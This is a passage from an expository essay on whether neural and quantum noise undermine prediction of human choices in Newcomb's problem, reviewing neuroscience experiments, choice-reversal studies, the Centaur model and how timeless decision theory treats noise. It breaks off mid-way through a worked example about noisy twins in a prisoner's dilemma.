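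Nolte and his co-authors studied the consequences in a detailed simulation of a small piece of rat cortex, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. They restarted the simulation twice from the same complete saved state, using different random numbers each time. Within 20 milliseconds, the voltages in the two runs differed more than half as much as those in unrelated runs. The runs diverged almost as fast when random failures at synapses were the only noise, but much more slowly with ion-channel noise alone.

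The researchers then fixed the random numbers, as Yudkowsky did when he replaced a brain's thermal fluctuations with a repeatable sequence, and added one extra spike to one neuron. The runs with and without the extra spike ended up with completely different patterns of spikes. So did runs that differed only by a minute pulse of current, which at first shifted most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds. The amplification came from the connections between neurons. When each neuron instead received a recording of its earlier input, so that the neurons could no longer affect one another, an extra spike caused only a small disturbance that soon faded.

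Experiments on living animals also show that a single spike can affect many other neurons. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding in cortex*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) recorded from the part of the rat cortex that processes touch from the whiskers, and found that one extra spike in one neuron produced about 28 additional spikes among the neurons it connects to. From this they calculated that a neuron's voltage must vary by about 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts for reasons unrelated to what the rat senses.

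Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex*, used light to trigger a few extra spikes in single neurons of awake, resting mice while monitoring 100 to 300 nearby neurons. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15% of the neighbours were firing more and fewer than 1% were firing less. By earlier estimates, a spike influences fewer than 1% of nearby neurons. Doubling the number of triggered spikes increased the neighbours' response by only about a fifth, and the response faded quickly once the stimulation stopped.

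The brain's overall activity need not depend on a single spike. London and colleagues argued that if the exact timing of spikes is so fragile, the brain can compute reliably only by using something less sensitive to noise. They considered very large, fast voltage changes that could override the noise, but rarely saw any. They concluded that the cortex probably relies on a rate code, in which the number of spikes that groups of neurons fire carries the information, rather than their exact timing.

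Averaging spike counts over many neurons reduces noise. If 10,000 neurons each fire 10 spikes, give or take 3, and their errors are independent, the average is accurate to about 0.03 spikes. But if an extra spike affects many neurons together, as in the rats and mice, their errors are partly shared, and adding more neurons will not remove the shared part.

Strong sensory input can also keep a network's activity consistent despite noise. When Nolte and colleagues fed signals recorded from moving whiskers into their simulation, some neurons fired at almost exactly the same times in every run, even with the noise still on. Direct outside input made up at most 7% of the connections onto these neurons, and most of the neurons needed the rest of the network to fire reliably. The connections that amplified a stray spike at rest thus helped the network respond consistently to a real signal. Hires,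 Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, found similar reliability in living mice. As the mice felt objects with their whiskers, the variation in the neurons' responses was often as small as is theoretically possible.

### Chaos in recordings of the brain

Amplification of this kind is a sign of chaos, which researchers have looked for directly in nervous systems. *Is there chaos in the brain?* (Korn and Faure, 2003) reviews their results. The main difficulty is that recordings of chaotic and noisy systems can look the same. Researchers therefore compare each recording with scrambled versions that keep its basic statistics but remove any chaotic pattern. As Korn and Faure note, nearly all the studies combined measurements with mathematical models of neurons, so the case for chaos rests partly on those models.

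The AI Impacts review largely follows theirs and adds later work. It finds good evidence of chaos in single neurons and small networks. In a group of neurons from guinea pigs, for example, small differences doubled about every 5 to 10 milliseconds. A difference that kept doubling at that rate would grow a millionfold in 100 to 200 milliseconds, which is less time than most decisions take.

But nervous systems also move in and out of chaos. A rabbit's smell-processing neurons fire chaotically until the rabbit meets a smell it has learned, then switch to a regular rhythm that differs for each smell. When a light flashes up to 9 times a second, the neurons of the retina respond identically to every flash. Above 9 flashes a second, the response repeats only on every second flash, above 12 on every fourth, and above 15 it is chaotic.

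Evidence about the whole brain is weaker. Scalp recordings show clear chaos during epileptic seizures, when small differences double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Researchers disagree about whether the signals during normal waking activity show chaos or noise.

AI Impacts explains that if every level from atoms to behaviour amplifies differences, atomic uncertainty, such as that from quantum events, will eventually change what a person does. If some level in between is not chaotic, it will average out the differences from below, and any unpredictability at higher levels must come from elsewhere, such as the person's surroundings. The reviewers found it hard to establish an unbroken chain of chaotic levels, but thought one likely in at least some important part of the brain under some circumstances.

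They nevertheless conclude that nobody could completely predict the dynamics of a human brain. That seems right if it means predicting every spike, but the predictor in Newcomb's problem only has to know whether the player will take one box or two. Meteorologists can similarly predict that Moscow will be colder than Cairo next January without predicting where each gust will blow.

### From a spike to an act

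Albrecht and Phillips followed the chain of causes as far as a coin toss. They used an estimate from earlier research that the timing of a nerve signal is uncertain by about one millisecond, which random changes in the number of open ion channels could explain. The times at which the hand releases and catches the coin are each uncertain by about that much.

In their example, the hand moves at 5 metres a second and the flip gives the coin another 5. A timing error of 1 millisecond at release changes the coin's flight time by 1 × 5/(5 + 5), or 0.5 milliseconds. Combining this with a similar error at the catch gives √2 × 0.5, or about 0.7 milliseconds. A coin one centimetre across, flipped at its edge at 5 metres a second, spins about 640 times a second. In 0.7 milliseconds it makes roughly half a turn, enough to change heads to tails. If the timing error is quantum in origin, the result of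 the toss is too.

Albrecht and Phillips call this a plausibility argument and say they have surely left out significant factors. The argument also depends heavily on the numbers they assume, and few coins are as small or spin as fast as theirs. If the coin spun a tenth as fast, the same timing error would amount to about a twentieth of a turn and would only occasionally change the result.

Even if the estimate is right, it applies to how the coin lands, not to the decision to toss it. A coin toss turns tiny differences in timing into different results, but someone who reaches for box B a millisecond late still takes box B. To change the choice, the noise would have to alter which option the relevant brain networks settle on.

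Small amounts of brain activity can influence behaviour. Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues used light to activate small groups of neurons in the cortex of mice, and varied the size of the group to find the fewest neurons whose activity the mice could perceive (*How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*). But deliberately making a group of neurons fire is different from a random failure at one synapse.

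Vision is another example of the nervous system amplifying a quantum event and then filtering it. The light-sensitive rods in the human eye can respond to a single photon, but according to AI Impacts, the retina does not seem to signal the brain until it has detected close to ten. A threshold like this stops most isolated events in the rods from reaching the brain.

None of these studies followed a quantum event in a brain through to a choice. Mainen and Sejnowski studied isolated cells, Nolte and colleagues used a simulation that made no decisions, and London and colleagues tracked the spread of a spike they had added. The mice in Ribeiro's experiment were resting. Each link has some support, but it is an inference that the links connect in a person making a decision. Testing this directly would require running a living brain twice from the same state, changing only how one molecule moved,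 which nobody can do.

### Thermal noise and quantum noise

Neuroscientists usually describe the noise in ion channels and synapses as thermal, or caused by the random motion of warm molecules. In classical physics, each molecule has an exact position and speed, and the motion looks random only because nobody knows them. If Albrecht and Phillips are right, the thermal noise in the brain's water is entirely quantum noise that collisions have amplified.

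Recordings from neurons cannot easily show where the randomness comes from. Both pictures give the same statistics for how often a channel opens, because physicists can calculate the spread of molecular speeds from the temperature without knowing the source of the randomness. Physicists often separate thermal from quantum effects in the laboratory by cooling a device until its thermal motion is negligible, but a neuron stops working long before it gets that cold.

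The distinction makes no difference to any realistic predictor. Someone who interviews the player, scans her brain or studies her past choices cannot track the molecules around each synapse, whichever kind of noise moves them. AI Impacts argues that even a superintelligence could not know the thermal motion of atoms in detail, because it could then violate the second law of thermodynamics. By opening and closing a tiny gate to let only fast molecules through, it could heat one container of gas at the expense of another without doing any work. This argument goes a little too far. In the usual analysis, the second law allows such knowledge, but the superintelligence must eventually erase its records of the molecules, which takes at least as much work as it could gain from the temperature difference.

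The distinction between classical and quantum noise does matter for an idealised predictor who can copy a brain exactly, as Andy's experimenters copied him. Purely classical noise would not stop the copy from repeating the original's choice, but quantum noise could, either because the no-cloning theorem rules out an exact copy of an unknown quantum state or because, on a collapse theory, the same state can lead to different outcomes by chance. Whatever the source of the noise, how predictable the choice is still depends on how much noise there is and what the brain does with it.

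### Close choices and settled ones

In a simple model, the chance that a random error changes a decision depends on how strongly the person's reasons favour one option. Suppose the brain adds up the considerations for one-boxing, subtracts those for two-boxing, and adds a random error drawn from a bell curve centred on zero before acting on the total. If the considerations balance exactly, the error determines the choice, and each option has a probability of 50%. If they favour one-boxing by one standard deviation of the error, the probability of one-boxing is about 84%. At three standard deviations it is about 99.9%, and at five the person would two-box about once in 3.5 million decisions.

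It is plausible that molecular noise sometimes decides a fast choice between nearly equal options, such as which of two identical apples to take. The evidence is consistent with this but does not prove it. Small differences can spread through a network in tens of milliseconds, the person has no strong preference for either apple, and her brain has little time to average over many spikes. If the noise is quantum, the exact state of her brain a minute earlier may not have determined which apple she would take.

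It is much less plausible that a quantum event would change a settled choice. Suppose someone has thought through Newcomb's problem and firmly believes that one-boxing will make her rich. A missing spike may delay her answer or change its wording, but her memories and beliefs will remain and push her towards the same choice. To make her take both boxes, noise would have to overcome that push for long enough for her to act. This could happen, but nothing in the experiments suggests that it is common.

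However, the outcome of a long deliberation is not always settled in advance. Noise might affect which memory or argument comes to mind first, and a person who happens to think of a good argument for two-boxing may then hold to it firmly. Her choice could then be very stable when she acts, even though it was open an hour earlier. A predictor who examined her after she had made up her mind would have a much easier task than one who had to forecast her choice before she had heard of the problem.

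## How predictable are people's choices in practice?

Asking a person the same question twice is an easy way to test how settled her choices are. Economists have often done this with lotteries. A participant might choose between a 50% chance of $20 and a guaranteed $9, answer many other questions, and face the same choice again on another day. If she switches, something besides the two options must have affected at least one of her answers.

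### Repeated lotteries

*Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data* (Hey and Orme, 1994) used 100 questions of this type, each asked on two separate occasions, to compare theories of how people value risks. Under the standard theory, expected utility, a person multiplies the value she places on each prize by its probability, adds up the results, and takes the lottery with the higher total. Someone who followed that rule exactly would never change her choice unless her tastes changed or the totals were equal. People do change their choices, so economists usually add a random error to the value of each lottery when they fit a theory to the data.

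In experiments like this, people commonly switch their choice on roughly 15% to 30% of the pairs. Suppose a person picks lottery A with probability p each time, and her two answers are independent. The probability that she picks A and then B, or B and then A, is 2p(1 − p). A reversal rate of 20% then means that she picks her usual favourite about 89% of the time. But she would also reverse 20% of her choices if she were equally likely to pick either lottery on two-fifths of the pairs and always chose the same way on the rest. The two cases can't be told apart from the average rate alone.

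In 1959 the philosopher Donald Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak remarked that one could interpret every inconsistency as indifference. On that view, a person who switches hasn't made a mistake, because neither lottery was better for her. She may also switch because, between the two sessions, she thought of a better way to compare the lotteries or became more cautious. In that case, in the terms of timeless decision theory, she carried out a different computation the second time.

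### The logistic model of noisy choice

In the usual model of noisy choice, the probability of picking an option rises smoothly with its advantage in value. If options A and B have values V(A) and V(B), the probability of choosing A is:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V(A) − V(B))))

The number β measures how closely the person's choices follow the values. If β is zero, she picks at random, and the larger β is, the less random her choices are. The formula gives nearly the same curve as adding a bell-shaped random error to her reasons would.

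Suppose β is 1 per dollar and a participant values one lottery at $10.00 and another at $9.90. The difference is 0.1, and e^(−0.1) is about 0.905, so she picks the better lottery with a probability of 1/1.905, or 52.5%. If she values the second lottery at only $2, the difference is 8, and e^(−8) is about 0.0003, so she picks the better lottery 99.97% of the time.

| Difference in value | Probability of picking the better option | Probability of a reversal if asked twice |
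|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 52.5% | 49.9% |
| $1 | 73.1% | 39.3% |
| $3 | 95.3% | 9.0% |
| $8 | 99.97% | 0.07% |

Halving β to double the noise hardly affects the near tie, where the probability falls to 51.2%. With a difference of $8, the participant would pick the worse lottery about once in 56 choices, far more often than before but still rarely. Noise therefore decides the outcome mainly when a person is close to indifferent.

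The model has known weaknesses. Almost anyone offered $10.00 or $9.90 in cash takes the larger sum every time, although the difference is as small as in the first example. Noise seems to come largely from the difficulty of comparing the options, and options that are close in value can still be easy to compare. The difference in expected utility also doesn't fully explain how often people change their answers to questions they find hard.

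Large sums do not always make a choice clear-cut. In Newcomb's problem, someone who finds the arguments for one-boxing and two-boxing equally convincing may be close to indifferent even with a million dollars at stake.

Estimates of β also reflect mistakes in the economist's model. Camerer (1989), in *An Experimental Test of Several Generalized Utility Theories*, offered people many pairs of gambles and found that no theory could explain all of their choices. If a theory gives the wrong value for a gamble, the fitted model will count people's consistent preferences as noise.

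### Forecasting a button press from a brain scan

Neuroscientists have tried to predict choices from brain activity, mostly choices that people have no reason to make one way or the other. In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Soon, Brass and colleagues asked people in a scanner to relax and press a left or right button whenever they felt the urge. A new letter appeared on a screen every half-second, and participants reported which letter was showing when they became aware of their decision. In 88.6% of cases, they placed the decision within the second before the press.

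The scanner used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity after a delay of several seconds. The researchers trained a program to recognise patterns of brain activity that preceded left and right presses, then tested it on other presses. In the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, the patterns carried some information about the choice 7 seconds before participants were aware of it. Allowing for the delay in the blood signal, the researchers estimated that the underlying neural activity occurred up to 10 seconds before awareness.

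The forecasts in this result were weak, though it is famous for how early the signal appeared. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* (Guggisberg and Mottaz, 2013) gives the accuracy of the early forecasts as 55–60%, while guessing would be right half the time. In information theory, a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a forecast that is right 60% of the time still leaves about 0.97 bits.

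Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, repeated the experiment with a more powerful scanner and again found predictive patterns in the frontopolar cortex. These patterns became more stable as the decision approached. The researchers had first screened out anyone who chose one button more than twice as often as the other. This made sense for studying the brain, but it removed some of the most predictable people. A forecaster without a scanner could predict such a person's choices correctly more than two-thirds of the time by always naming her favourite button.

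Lages, Boyle and Jaworska (2013), in *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes?*, objected that people are poor at choosing randomly. People trying to be spontaneous tend to switch buttons too often, with a probability of about 0.6. When the researchers ran a purely behavioural version of the button task, a program given only a participant's previous press predicted the next one 64.1% of the time. They suspected that the scanner had picked up leftover traces of the previous choice.

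Soon, Allefeld and colleagues (2014) agreed in their reply, *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices*, that the previous press predicts the next one, with 62–64% accuracy in their own data. The presses were still close to random, at about 0.95 bits each. To test whether the brain signal was a leftover trace of the previous choice, the researchers trained the program to identify that choice from the same scans. If it were a trace, the program should have done this better than it predicted the next choice, but it found no usable information about the previous one.

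That is good evidence against leftover traces as the explanation. But it doesn't make the scanner better at prediction, since anyone who wrote down the last button press could predict about as well.

### Is the readiness potential accumulated noise?

Electrodes on the scalp also record a slow drift in voltage, called the readiness potential, that starts a second or more before a spontaneous movement. Many researchers took it to mean that the brain begins preparing a movement before the person is aware of deciding to move.

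Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, suggested that much of the drift could be noise. In their model, a level of activity starts at zero and changes at each moment:

change in level = constant push + random noise − leak × current level

The person moves when the level reaches a threshold. The push represents the general demand to move at some point during the trial. The leak stops the level from climbing indefinitely, and the noise makes it fluctuate, so the time it takes to reach the threshold varies from trial to trial.

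Researchers find the readiness potential by lining up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging the activity before it. In the model, the level must be at the threshold whenever a movement occurs, so the average rises towards the threshold even without a deliberate build-up. Similarly, if we lined up share prices at their record highs, the average would climb steadily beforehand even if prices moved at random.

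Schurger and his co-authors chose the model's settings to match how long participants waited before pressing a button. With the same settings, the model also reproduced the shape of the readiness potential, accounting for 96% of its variation over time. They then played clicks at unpredictable moments and told participants to press as fast as possible when they heard one. If the level wanders constantly, it should sometimes be near the threshold when a click comes, and the response should then be quick. As expected from the model, a drift like the readiness potential preceded the fastest responses, although participants could not have been preparing for the clicks.

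Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time...*, replaced the 2012 model's noise, which was independent from moment to moment, with slower fluctuations like those in real brains. Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, pointed out that nobody had measured the proposed fluctuations directly. They also ran the 2012 model 10,000 times and found that, by the time the level crossed the threshold, the constant push had contributed 0.7 units on average and the noise about zero. The noise still explained why the level crossed earlier in some trials than in others.

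Their more serious challenge is a rival model with no noise during the trial. Each trial begins with a random starting level and speed, and the level then climbs in a straight line at that speed. This model fits the readiness potential about as well and also explains the fast responses to clicks.

The two models differ greatly on how early someone could forecast the press. If the rival model is right, an observer who could read the starting level and speed could calculate the moment of the press at the start of the trial. If Schurger's model is right, much of what will determine that moment has not happened yet when the trial starts. Existing recordings do not show which model is right, and *Probing for intentions* describes the meaning of the readiness potential as still contested. Both models concern when a person moves, not which option she takes.

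### Predicting choices from past behaviour

The broadest recent attempt to predict choices uses only records of behaviour. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues collected data from 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. The topics included gambling, memory, learning and planning. The researchers wrote out each participant's session as text, including the instructions and every choice. They then further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 to predict the choices, and called the result Centaur.

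For the main test, the researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. Before each choice, Centaur had access to what that participant had already done in the session. The researchers scored it by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the option the person picked, averaged over all responses, so a lower score is better. For example, a forecaster who gives each of two options 50% scores 0.69, and one who always gives the right option 90% scores 0.11.

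| Test | Centaur | Llama without further training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A gambling task with three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

Centaur's score of 0.44 means that it assigned an average probability of 64% to the choice the person made, compared with 57% for the specialised models. (This is a geometric mean, not the share of choices that Centaur would guess correctly.) Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers could compare them. The rows of the table aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differ in how many answers they allow and how hard they are to predict.

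Critics have mostly disputed what Binz and colleagues infer from these scores. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. Centaur could probably model any data with enough statistical regularity, including data that no human produced. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that a system can match human answers without reaching them the way people do, so similar behaviour alone is not evidence of a similar mind.

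These are strong objections to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind, but they don't make its forecasts less accurate. If the critics are right, a forecaster can predict a person's choices fairly well without following anything like that person's reasoning.

### What the scores measure

These results measure different aspects of predictability. Centaur's scores and the scanner's accuracy measure how well people can forecast choices with today's data and methods. Reversal rates come closer to measuring the noise in a person. None of these experiments measured the limit set by physics, which is the accuracy of the best forecast that anyone could make from the complete physical state of the person and her surroundings at a given time.

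A forecaster can do badly even if people's choices contain no noise. Suppose half of a population always picks tea and the other half always picks coffee. Someone who knows only this will predict a stranger's choice correctly half the time. Centaur has a milder form of this problem. Its input includes what a participant did earlier in the session but generally not her age, personality or circumstances, which Binz and colleagues hope to add to the data.

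Reversals can also make choices look noisier than they are. If a woman chooses cake when she is hungry and fruit when she is not, and she is hungry half the time, she will change her answer on half of repeated questions. An observer who knew when she last ate could predict every choice. Repeating a question is only a rough test of whether a copy of the person would choose the same way, because the person's state has changed by the second time.

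Even the noise that remains in a person's choices after we account for her reasons may not be fundamental. Bogler and colleagues distinguish "objectively random" fluctuations from "epistemically random" ones, which look random only because we lack information. Either kind can produce the same waiting times and readiness potential.

Choices that look like noise under one model can be predictable under a better one. Binz and colleagues examined an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. DeepSeek-R1, an AI model, generated the hypothesis that participants picked the product with more positive ratings and used the most reliable expert to break ties. On a standard measure of fit, where lower is better, this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5. The researchers looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and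 the rule did not, and found that people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A new rule, which took a weighted average of counting positive ratings and following the most reliable expert, scored 71.7.

Any accuracy that someone reliably achieves in predicting choices is a minimum for what is physically possible, because extra information can't make the best possible forecast worse. A forecaster can always ignore it. If a brain scan allows 60% accuracy several seconds before a button press, the complete state of the brain at that moment must allow at least 60%, and could allow up to 100%. Low accuracy in a study therefore doesn't show that choices are physically hard to predict.

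The tasks are also unusually hard to forecast. Researchers who study noise learn little from questions that everyone answers the same way, and those who study spontaneous action remove any reason to prefer one button over another. Low accuracy on such tasks is therefore weak evidence about how predictable people are when they have strong reasons for a choice.

High forecasting scores are more informative than low ones. If someone could forecast a certain kind of choice a day ahead with 99% accuracy, then all the noise during that day, including quantum events, could make the best possible forecast wrong at most 1% of the time.

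## Can a noisy brain still compute a fixed function?

Suppose a woman is about to face Newcomb's problem. Noise in her brain gives her a 90% chance of one-boxing and a 10% chance of two-boxing, and no fact about her present state would improve that forecast. A fixed function has one output for each input, yet she could make either choice with the same beliefs and desires. We can still describe her with a fixed function, but we have to decide where in the description the noise belongs.

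### Three places to put the noise

One option is to treat the noise as a malfunction. Her decision function outputs "one-box", and one time in ten her brain fails to carry this out, just as a cosmic ray can make a calculator show the wrong product. If f(x) is the function's output in situation x and ε is the error rate, she does f(x) with probability 1 − ε. This keeps the original model almost intact, because the function still has a single output, which her copies share. But the function no longer always describes what she does. Advice about its output is advice about what to decide, and she may do something else.

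Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a puzzle in which that difference matters, the Cosmic Ray Problem, and the online essay *Decisions are not about changing the world* works through it. A woman can take $1 or $100. With a very small probability ε, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she decided, and she must then pay $1,000 for a check-up in hospital. The expected results of her two possible decisions are:

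- Decide on the $100: (1 − ε) × $100 + ε × ($1 − $1,000) = $100 − $1,099ε
- Decide on the $1: (1 − ε) × $1 + ε × ($100 − $1,000) = $1 − $901ε

Deciding on the $100 is better whenever ε is below 50%. Someone who evaluates acts instead of decisions can get this wrong. Suppose the woman follows EDT and is more certain that she will decide on the $1 than that no ray will strike. Taking the $100 would then probably mean that a ray had struck, so she values that act at about −$900 and takes the $1. She avoids this mistake if she compares the possible outputs of her decision function, because neither output makes a cosmic ray more likely.

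Deviations from a fixed function are most naturally seen as malfunctions when they are rare. If a person one-boxes 55% of the time, we have little reason from the statistics alone to call the other 45% mistakes.

Alternatively, we can treat the noise as an input. The choice is then f(x, r), where r is a random draw. For example, r might be a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the function might output "one-box" if r is below 0.9 and "two-box" otherwise. Given both x and r, only one output is possible. In Yudkowsky's terms, the noise is one more input that must be specified before an algorithm becomes a computation.

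We can rewrite any random behaviour in this form, so we can always use the input reading. On this reading, however, two copies with different draws carry out different computations, like two calculators given different sums, so their outputs may differ even though they share the procedure and the situation. If a collapse theory is true, a predictor who examines the woman at 7 a.m. cannot find r either, because the random event has not happened yet.

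The function is also not unique. A second function might output "one-box" if r is above 0.1 and "two-box" otherwise. It also outputs "one-box" 90% of the time, but given the same draws, the two functions would agree on only 80% of them. We could not tell from any record of the woman's choices which function is hers. So there may be no fact about what she would have done on a particular occasion if the noise had been the same but the prize had been larger.

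The last option is to let the function output probabilities. The woman's function then outputs "one-box with probability 0.9", and so do her copies' functions, whatever the noise does in each of them. This restores a common output, but that output is no longer an act, so FDT now has to compare sets of probabilities instead of comparing one-boxing with two-boxing.

People usually deliberate about which act to perform, rather than what probability to give it. The woman concludes that she should take box B alone, and her brain turns that conclusion into the act with probability 0.9. If she had concluded the opposite, her probability of one-boxing might have been 0.1. If so, the two outputs she is choosing between are 0.9 and 0.1.

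| Reading of the noise | The function | What two copies share | What the reading gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | f(x) = an act | The act they should both perform | A function that describes every act |
| Input | f(x, r) = an act | The procedure, but not the draw r | A common output |
| Probabilities as output | p(x) = the probability of each act | The probabilities | An output that is itself an act |

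The readings are compatible. We get p(x) from f(x, r) by working out the share of draws that lead to each act. The malfunction reading adds the claim that one of the acts is correct.

### How timeless decision theory treats noise

Yudkowsky uses all three readings in his account of TDT, without separating them. He treats noise as a malfunction when he returns to the two calculators. An observer who has learned the product may still be slightly unsure what each screen will show, since stray radiation might strike the circuits. The remaining uncertainties about the two screens are independent, so the diagram needs no shared node for them.

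He treats noise as an input, and imagines replacing the brain's thermal fluctuations with pseudo-random numbers. If the numbers had the same long-run frequencies as the fluctuations and did not correlate with anything else in the person's thinking, he would expect the mind to work essentially as before.

This assumes that thinking depends on the statistics of the noise and not on its source. That is reasonable for synapses, because a neuron responds to the chemical a vesicle releases in the same way whether a quantum event or a formula determined the release. The assumption would fail if Penrose were right that human thought is not computable, because no formula could then reproduce what the brain does.

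The replacement also changes how two brains are related, which matters more for Newcomb's problem. A pseudo-random generator calculates its numbers from a starting number, called a seed, which is part of Andy's stored state. Anyone who copies Andy copies the seed, and with it all the noise he will ever have, so Andy and his simulation make the same choice even when noise decides it. Quantum noise is independent in each brain, so their choices would sometimes differ, even though Andy on his own would behave much the same with either kind of noise. The argument for one-boxing depends on the two choices matching, so the replacement assumes the point that the quantum objection questions.

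Yudkowsky's remark about clinical trials illustrates the problem. Researchers can safely use a pseudo-random generator to decide which patients get a drug, unless someone has already used the same generator and seed to assign the same patients in an earlier trial. The patients who receive the new drug would then be exactly those who received the old one. Each list looks random on its own, so the match is visible only when we compare them.

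Yudkowsky meant the replacement to clarify the principle. He later considers a predictor that cannot simulate Andy exactly. This predictor might simulate Andy a million times, in rooms with walls of every colour except green, find that 999 in 1,000 of the simulated Andys one-box, and be 99.9% confident that the real Andy, in a green room, will one-box too. If Andy were so unstable that a change to a few neurons could reverse his decision, perhaps 70% of the simulations would go one way and 30% the other. In either case, the predictor could report at most a probability, as on the third reading.

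Yudkowsky doubts that many people are so finely balanced over Newcomb's problem that a tiny disturbance would change their choice. To the extent that Andy chooses "rationally and for good reasons", Yudkowsky does not expect the exact temperature or brightness of the room to affect his decision. He jokes that a philosopher who bothers to argue that tiny disturbances defeat the predictor probably has such strong opinions about the problem that the predictor could easily predict his choice. Yudkowsky would be sceptical of a report that someone could talk to people for an hour and then predict their answers with 90% accuracy, but he could be persuaded.

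This argument moves rather quickly from irrelevant information to noise. Andy can notice the colour of the walls and disregard it, but he cannot disregard a synapse that fails. The margin by which his reasons favour one option protects his choice from noise, and good reasons don't guarantee a wide margin. Someone who weighs both sides fairly may come close to a tie, while a stubborn person with poor reasons may give the same answer every time. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore more convincing for settled choices than for rational ones.

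A procedure can also include random steps and still give an almost certain result. Yudkowsky gives the example of a test that mathematicians use to check whether a large number is prime. Each round uses a randomly chosen number, and a composite number passes a round with a probability of at most 1/4. The probability that it passes ten independent rounds is at most about one in a million. The random draws have no effect on whether the number is prime, and they hardly ever affect the test's verdict. A brain that averages over many unreliable synapses could be similar, in that r could contain plenty of noise while very few values of r would change the choice.

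To represent a predictor who is usually right, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the output of Andy's computation to the prediction, and attaches a probability to each forecast given each output. He points the arrow this way because changing Andy's computation would change the prediction, but not the reverse. He calls the reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc". He also says that, in the cases he discusses, this uncertainty does not change TDT's advice if the probabilities approach 0 or 1. That does not cover an Andy whose choices split 70 to 30. The arrow also allows only for errors in the forecast. If noise can change what Andy does, the diagram needs another random influence between his computation and his act.

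Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that quantum physics complicates his account of the dice. This concession is relevant to whether such influences are independent. Entangled particles share a joint quantum state and can give linked results that their individual states do not account for. For two brains to have noise linked in this way, particles in one would have to stay entangled with particles in the other and influence both choices. Nobody has found evidence of this, so it is reasonable to treat the noise in separate brains as independent.

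### What one copy's choice reveals about the other's

If two copies of a person each choose option A with probability 0.9 and option B with probability 0.1, and their noise is independent, they agree 82% of the time. Both choose A with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and both choose B with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

The copies usually match, but someone who already knows that each chooses A with probability 0.9 learns nothing about one copy's choice by watching the other. If she sees the first copy choose A, the probability that the second also chooses A is 0.81/0.9, which is still 0.9. If she sees the first choose B, the probability that the second chooses A is 0.09/0.1, which is also 0.9. Similarly, two coins that are each loaded to land heads 90% of the time usually match, even though the tosses are independent.

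Now suppose the observer does not know what the function outputs. She thinks it equally likely that both copies choose A with probability 0.9 and that both choose A with probability 0.1. Before she sees anything, each copy has a 50% chance of choosing A in her eyes. Then the first copy chooses A. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the shared figure is 0.9 rises to:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

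The probability that the second copy chooses A is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Seeing one choice has raised her forecast of the other from 50% to 82%.

The copies agree 82% of the time in both cases, so the rate of agreement does not measure how much someone can learn about one choice from the other. The observer in the second case learns something because the first choice is evidence about the function, which governs both copies. The noise only weakens this link between the choices. If she thinks the function's output is equally likely to be p or 1 − p, the probability that the second copy does what the first did is p² + (1 − p)².

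| Probability of the act the function favours | Probability that the second copy matches the first |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 99% | 98% |
| 100% | 100% |

The top row is a pair of unrelated quantum devices, and the bottom row is Andy with his perfect simulation. A person whose reasons affect her probabilities belongs somewhere below the top row, but the quantum objection treats people as if they belonged in it.

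Someone still deliberating is in a similar position to the uninformed observer. She does not yet know whether her reasoning will favour A or B, but her copy is working through the same reasoning, so she can expect both of them to reach the same conclusion. If a synapse then misfires and she does the opposite of what she concluded, her copy does not share that error.

### Twins who can disagree

Philosophers often test decision theories with a prisoner's dilemma between twins. In the cleanest version, the players are a deterministic AI system and a perfect copy of it, in separate rooms with identical inputs. Each can give the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself, and each cares only about its own money. Whatever the copy does, taking brings $1,000 more, so CDT recommends taking. But both are certain to do the same thing, so each gets $1,000,000 if both give and $1,000 if both take.

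*Decisions are not about changing the world* discusses a similar pair, who know that they reason in the same way, and counts only two possible worlds, one in which both cooperate and one in which both defect. On this account, a world in which they differ is no more possible than one in which 1 equals 2. That is right for deterministic twins but not for noisy ones. Noisy twins can compute the same function and still act differently, because each makes an independent random draw. If each gives with probability 0.9, they act differently 18% of the time.

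The case for giving survives without the certainty. Suppose that a conclusion in favour of giving makes each twin give with probability 0.9, and that a conclusion in favour of taking reduces this to 0.1. Each twin's expected payoff is then:

- Both conclude that they should give: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $900,100
- Both conclude that they should take: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $100,900

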